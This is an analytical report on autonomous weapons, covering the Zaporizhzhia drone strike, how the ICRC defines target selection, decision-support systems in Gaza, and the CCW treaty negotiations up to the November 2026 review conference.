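Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) went further than the facts they reported. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose only among the objects there. The three victims died because the drone failed to get round a building, not because the software selected them. People put them in danger by deciding to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The ICRC's proposed limits would have prohibited the attack both because a propane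 tank is not military by nature and because civilians were present. Existing law also prohibited it, unless the station was serving the Ukrainian army.

### Who chose the target?

The ICRC asks whether a person chose the specific target, and the Zaporizhzhia case shows a gap in that test. An operator might mark one lorry, a row of parked lorries, a petrol station or a square kilometre of countryside. The lorry is clearly a specific target and the square kilometre clearly isn't, but the ICRC has not said how precise a choice must be to count. On a strict reading, the Molniya was autonomous because nobody picked out a particular tank, while on a looser reading it was not, because its operators chose the petrol station and the software handled the last stretch.

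In 2025 the ICRC classed ordinary terminal guidance as non-autonomous. That classification depends on the software staying with the object the operator marked. If smoke hides a lorry for two seconds and the software then locks on to a similar one beside it, the drone hits a lorry the operator did not choose. In that attack, a weapon designed to be guided has worked like an autonomous one. The operator may also have lost the link by then and be unable to correct the error. Terminal guidance therefore carries some of the risks that worry the ICRC, even though the ICRC's proposed rules would not cover it.

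Targeting decision-support systems raise the opposite problem, because a person makes the final choice but software has prepared everything it is based on. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* treats a widely cited figure, that algorithmic systems in Gaza generated lists of up to 37,000 targets, as an example of autonomous weapons at work. Under the ICRC's definition it isn't one if a person approved each strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) is more careful, although the campaign strongly supports a treaty. It gives Ukraine as its example of deployed autonomous weapons and puts Israel's systems in Gaza under "military AI more broadly".

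Critics find the distinction thin because an army can save a great deal of labour by reviewing proposals faster, without changing the legal classification under the ICRC's test. Suppose one officer had to review 37,000 proposals. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, or 770 eight-hour days. At twenty seconds each, it would take 26 days. Both review times are invented for illustration.

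Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. An unnamed critic quoted by the news agency IPS said of drones that armies will always claim a human is in ultimate control, even when AI has identified the target, selected the weapon and laid out the whole decision for that person to approve.

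These objections show that approval can be empty, but not that it always is. An officer who rejects one proposal in five is making a choice that no autonomous weapon allows. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two academics who favour binding rules, keep this distinction in a September 2026 article for Asia Times, writing that AI-enabled systems already shape how people perceive targets, while an autonomous weapon takes over the targeting itself. The distinction is worth keeping for a treaty, which has to define what it bans, but it is a poor guide to how much human judgement went into a particular strike. Judging that would require records of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected proposals.

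### Sudan, Iran and Lebanon

Claims about other wars often blur the same categories. In a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint, Reuters described the weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as "AI-assisted semi-autonomous". The German research institute GIGA goes further, claiming that armies have deployed autonomous weapons in all three places and that these weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. If "semi-autonomous" means that a person still picks the target, the two descriptions cannot both be right under the ICRC's definition. To confirm GIGA's claim about Sudan, researchers would need to identify a weapon and find evidence that its software selected what it struck. A count of drone attacks would not be enough, because a drone can also attack under a remote pilot's control or by flying to set coordinates.

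On Iran, Stop Killer Robots refers to reports that link American use of military AI to serious harm to civilians, but again it does not call the systems autonomous weapons. Like the claims about Gaza, this one concerns how people found or approved targets. In Lebanon, Israel has long used remotely piloted drones, so a precise strike on a car or a flat is no evidence that software selected the target.

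### What a strike can reveal

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, explained in 2021 why autonomous use is hard to prove: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The crater and the video of the impact are the same either way. Investigators can find a computer in the wreckage and sometimes recover its software, as in Zaporizhzhia, but an army could encrypt the software, and many drones leave little to examine. Reliable proof would require launch settings and radio logs, which only the attacker has. Near Bakhmut, even the attacker had no video and had to send other drones to find out what had happened.

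The people who could supply evidence also have reasons to distort it. A manufacturer benefits from claiming its weapons are autonomous, an army whose rules forbid autonomous attacks benefits from keeping quiet about them, and a government under attack benefits from exposing the enemy's use of them. The few documented cases could therefore reflect a handful of trials or routine use.

ICRC (2026), a position paper from March, defines autonomous weapons as those that "can select and engage" targets without further human intervention. Read literally, this definition includes a Kargu-2 even when someone flies it by hand. Inspectors could apply such a rule more easily because they could classify a weapon from its design, but they still would not know how an army had used it.

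### The five trends

The verdicts below concern the direction of change, since the evidence cannot support a rate.

| What the ICRC expected | Verdict | Main evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More artificial intelligence and machine learning | Met | Guidance software on both sides in Ukraine; recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia wreck | Reporters; Ukrainian investigators |
| Use against people and more kinds of object | Partly met | Propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia; soldiers near Bakhmut | Ukrainian investigators; a drone maker |
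| More mobility, wider areas, longer periods, multiple strikes | Partly met, for mobility | Drones searching a defined area near Bakhmut | A drone maker |
| Use in cities and towns | Partly met | The Zaporizhzhia strike | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| No effective supervision or way to intervene | Partly met | Drones without a link near Bakhmut; weapons programmed to need none in Libya | A drone maker; the UN panel |

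**Machine learning.** The expected growth in machine learning is well established for drones in general, but less so for autonomous weapons, the subject of the ICRC's forecast, because much of the new software does terminal guidance. The move from radar signals to camera images matters more than the amount of software. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon developed in the 1980s, homes in on radar emissions, and Kallenborn remarked that a child in the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. Image recognition might mistake that child for a soldier. The ICRC also feared weapons that change their own targeting during use. Neither the Bakhmut account nor the Zaporizhzhia investigation describes one, so the worst form of what the ICRC called "unpredictability by design" has not been shown.

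**People and other objects.** Targeting propane tanks is a clear departure from the 2021 baseline of missiles, radars and military vehicles. The only evidence of attacks on people is an ambiguous passage by a UN panel and one manufacturer's account. The technology needed is modest, which makes both plausible and gives reason to expect such attacks, but doesn't prove that any have happened.

**Mobility, area, time and repeated strikes.** Only mobility has clearly changed, from weapons that were mostly fixed in place to small drones that fly to the enemy. The Harpy could already search for up to nine hours, far longer than a small quadcopter's battery lasts. In Zaporizhzhia, the software had one petrol station to search and the drone could strike once. The ICRC imagined a single weapon attacking one target after another over a wide area, and none of these incidents comes close to that.

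A strike in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians shows that autonomous weapons can be used in cities, but one strike doesn't show a pattern. Automatic air defence over a city would not count towards the trend that worried the ICRC, because those weapons aim at incoming munitions.

Of the five expected trends, the loss of supervision has the strongest explanation, because jamming removes the real-time supervision on which the 2021 baseline rested. An army that forbids autonomous target selection, as Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly does, can still be unable to call off a drone in its last seconds. The loss of supervision has therefore gone further than autonomous targeting, and part of it falls outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons.

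## How the treaty talks have gone since 2021

While armies brought more autonomy to the battlefield, governments in Geneva argued over whether to write new law about it. Nearly all of them accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether that law is enough.

### The dispute over binding law

The ICRC wants a treaty mainly to settle which autonomous weapons existing law already forbids and to add rules that the law lacks, above all a ban on targeting people. Austria made the first point in September 2026, when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" at a meeting to prepare for the November review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-made transcript of that meeting.

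Some governments add that the law leaves a gap in accountability, because it places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts from 2024 to 2026, described this view to Reuters in the report carried by ThePrint. The argument is weaker than the ICRC's other two. A commander who activates a weapon already has legal duties, so there is a gap only when nobody could have foreseen the strike. A treaty would close that gap only by specifying who is responsible for such strikes or by banning weapons that cause them.

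Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with the law, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. The United States wanted governments to spell out how existing rules apply and to voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026), a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the January 2023 version. The directive requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons, but it bans no category of weapon. A directive can be far more detailed than a treaty, and a department can update it as the technology changes.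 However, a later administration can also loosen it without other countries' consent, and it does not bind America's adversaries.

Singapore shares the aim of binding rules but raised a more practical objection, doubting that a treaty would work if the states best able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. American policy on landmines gives some support to both sides. The United States showed restraint for a time without a treaty, but a new defence secretary could end that restraint on his own authority.

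### How one state can block a mandate

Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes only if none of the CCW's 128 parties objects. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore block one on its own, by agreeing to more talks but withholding its consent whenever someone proposes negotiating one. Governments that want a treaty have to weaken their own text to win the objectors' consent. In return, the states with the most advanced weapons keep taking part in the talks.

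Support for negotiations grew quickly despite this. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the experts' working draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number had reached 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but they cannot adopt a mandate on their own because the CCW requires consensus.

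There are three ways round the obstacle:

- **Article 8 of the CCW.** Any party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of parties can have a conference called to consider it. Seventy parties would be five more than necessary, if all of them were willing to use this route. Panama suggested exploring it in September 2026. It would get a conference started, but the conference would probably work by consensus too.
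- **The UN General Assembly.** The Assembly decides by vote and could open negotiations of its own.
- **A separate treaty conference.** Willing states could negotiate among themselves, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

The last two would let supporters write stronger rules, but Russia, the United States and others might ignore them. Some treaty supporters also dislike the idea. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because splitting them among several forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also warned against fragmentation. The talks already overlap somewhat with separate UN discussions on military uses of AI in general, which Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe as a new forum.

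### Appeals and votes, 2021 to 2026

The ICRC's recommendation had little immediate effect on the talks. The experts could not agree on a report for the December 2021 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021). The conference kept the group going, and it met for another ten days in 2022.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW parties responded the next month with a more cautious mandate for the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The experts were to produce only its elements, and the mandate did not use the word "negotiate".

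The General Assembly began to vote on the subject the same autumn. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. No more than five states voted against in any of those years. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

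These large majorities supported fairly modest requests. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. His report of July 2024, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reproduces in part, summarised them "without prejudice to their individual positions". The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York. The 2025 resolution went further by calling on the CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A vote for any of these resolutions shows that a government wants the subject discussed, but it is weaker evidence that the government would sign a treaty.

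### The three recommendations in the experts' text

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already differed a good deal from what the ICRC had asked for, and the report the group adopted in September 2026 differed even more.

| ICRC recommendation | Rolling text, December 2025 | Agreed report, September 2026 |
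|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons | Prohibits use if the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited | No such ban; use and expected effects must be capable of being understood |
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | No ban; repeats the existing ban on attacking civilians | No ban |
| Limit targets, duration, area and situations of use | States "should" apply such limits | General rules of law and some basic measures of human control |
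| Ensure supervision and timely deactivation | States "should" ensure timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Human control and judgement required, with less operational detail |

The December text came closest to the ICRC's position in its ban on unpredictable weapons, but that ban covered only their use, while the ICRC also wanted to ban weapons designed to be unpredictable. The text tied the ban to what humanitarian law already requires and left out the ICRC's contested demand that users be able to explain a weapon's effects.

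The December text worded its prohibitions as obligations, but its limits were weaker because it introduced the measures for human control with "should". If states had adopted the draft as a treaty unchanged, the limits on area, duration and the number of strikes would have remained recommendations. The draft also used the term "military objects", where the ICRC wants military objectives by nature. Under the draft's wording, an army could argue that a civilian lorry carrying troops had become a military object.

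One measure addressed the ICRC's fear about machine learning. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". For example, a drone sent to attack radars could not have added lorries to its targets on its own. Norway said in September 2026 that the final report had dropped the requirement for a person to authorise such changes.

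### What the experts cut in September 2026

The drafts became stronger, then weaker. By the summer of 2026 the chair had added a paragraph on the predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability of autonomous weapons. In its August working paper, the ICRC argued that this paragraph and the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects together put the existing law against indiscriminate attacks into practice. The final report contains neither. The lost paragraph was a recent addition, though a widely supported one. Brazil wrongly complained that every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability; the December text contains none of those words.

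On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revised draft and explained part of the difficulty. He said some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed concepts in humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that session. He kept the paragraph and added clarifications, but it was dropped in the final negotiations.

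The chair had already removed another paragraph, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but its official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole. This last change matters for the ICRC's worry about police forces, because human rights law governs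 their use of force.

Opinions of the result differed widely. The chair called it "monumental". Germany called it an excellent result, given how many ways the process could have failed. Austria said it was much less ambitious than expected and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end", because it affirmed that people must keep control and judgement over the use of force and cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

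The ICRC argued that states could settle the two missing bans it had called for once they began to negotiate. The dispute over "shall" gives this some support, since it suggests that a government may object to treaty-like wording only because it has not yet agreed to write a treaty. But a government that would not accept the word "predictability" in a non-binding report seems unlikely to accept a legal ban built on it, and a consensus rule would let it block the ban too.

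### A definition based on capability

The group did agree on a definition, which it calls a working characterisation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes it from paragraph 25 of the report. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect without its operators intervening.

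Before the group adopted this wording, the chair explained that he understood the words "is capable of" to apply to everything after them, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. On his reading, it doesn't matter what a weapon was designed for or what its main function is. A Kargu-2 with a working autonomous mode would therefore count as an autonomous weapon however an army used it, as it would under the ICRC's own wording of March 2026.

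He also addressed how precisely a person must choose a target, a question raised by the strike in Zaporizhzhia. In the chair's account, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack picked themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects which objects in that category to hit, the weapon is autonomous. The Molniya would probably qualify on this reading, because its operators chose the petrol station but its software searched for a type of object there. The distinction is useful, but it concerns how people use a weapon, which makes it an awkward fit for a definition based on capability. It also rests partly on the chair's oral explanation, although Colombia and Ireland both said that future work should build on it.

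Sari finds another problem in the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helped. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second confirm it and a third guide the weapon, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, any of these sensors might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it and expects the question to come up again in any negotiations.

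Turkey joined the consensus only after putting a long list of reservations on record:

- The report creates no new legal obligations, and wherever it says "must" it refers to duties that a state already has.
- Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it will conduct such reviews only as far as its own obligations demand.
- "Control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use.
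- The group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

The last reservation shows how little the consensus settled. Brazil accepted the same report as a firm foundation for a binding protocol.

### The review conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments had already been far apart at the September meeting. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and others wanted a mandate to negotiate. Ireland said that merely extending the old mandate was "no longer appropriate", and the ICRC's delegate told the meeting that it was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Panama proposed that if the mandate was merely extended, the experts should meet for no more than five days.

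Russia also wanted a new mandate, but for a group that would remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and with subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. It did not rule out developing an instrument, but said this would require more detailed work than before. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject, wanted a mandate bold enough to allow real progress and balanced enough to win broad support. France preferred to negotiate an instrument but was ready to accept less.

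The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This is a broader group than the 76 that had backed negotiations in September, and some of the 98 may not be parties to the CCW. On 18 November the ICRC warned in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states "must act now" to preserve meaningful human control.

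The parties gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal force undecided. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, an outcome Ziegler (2026) describes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* as "only a minimal consensus".

The new mandate still goes further than the old one, because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just its elements. The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated one. But the Assembly had specified a convention, while the CCW parties left open whether they wanted a protocol, a declaration or guidelines. The result is fairly close to what the United States had asked for in September, with more time for detailed work and no commitment to binding law. It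 also means states have missed the 2026 deadline in the joint appeal, which the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had renewed only in August.
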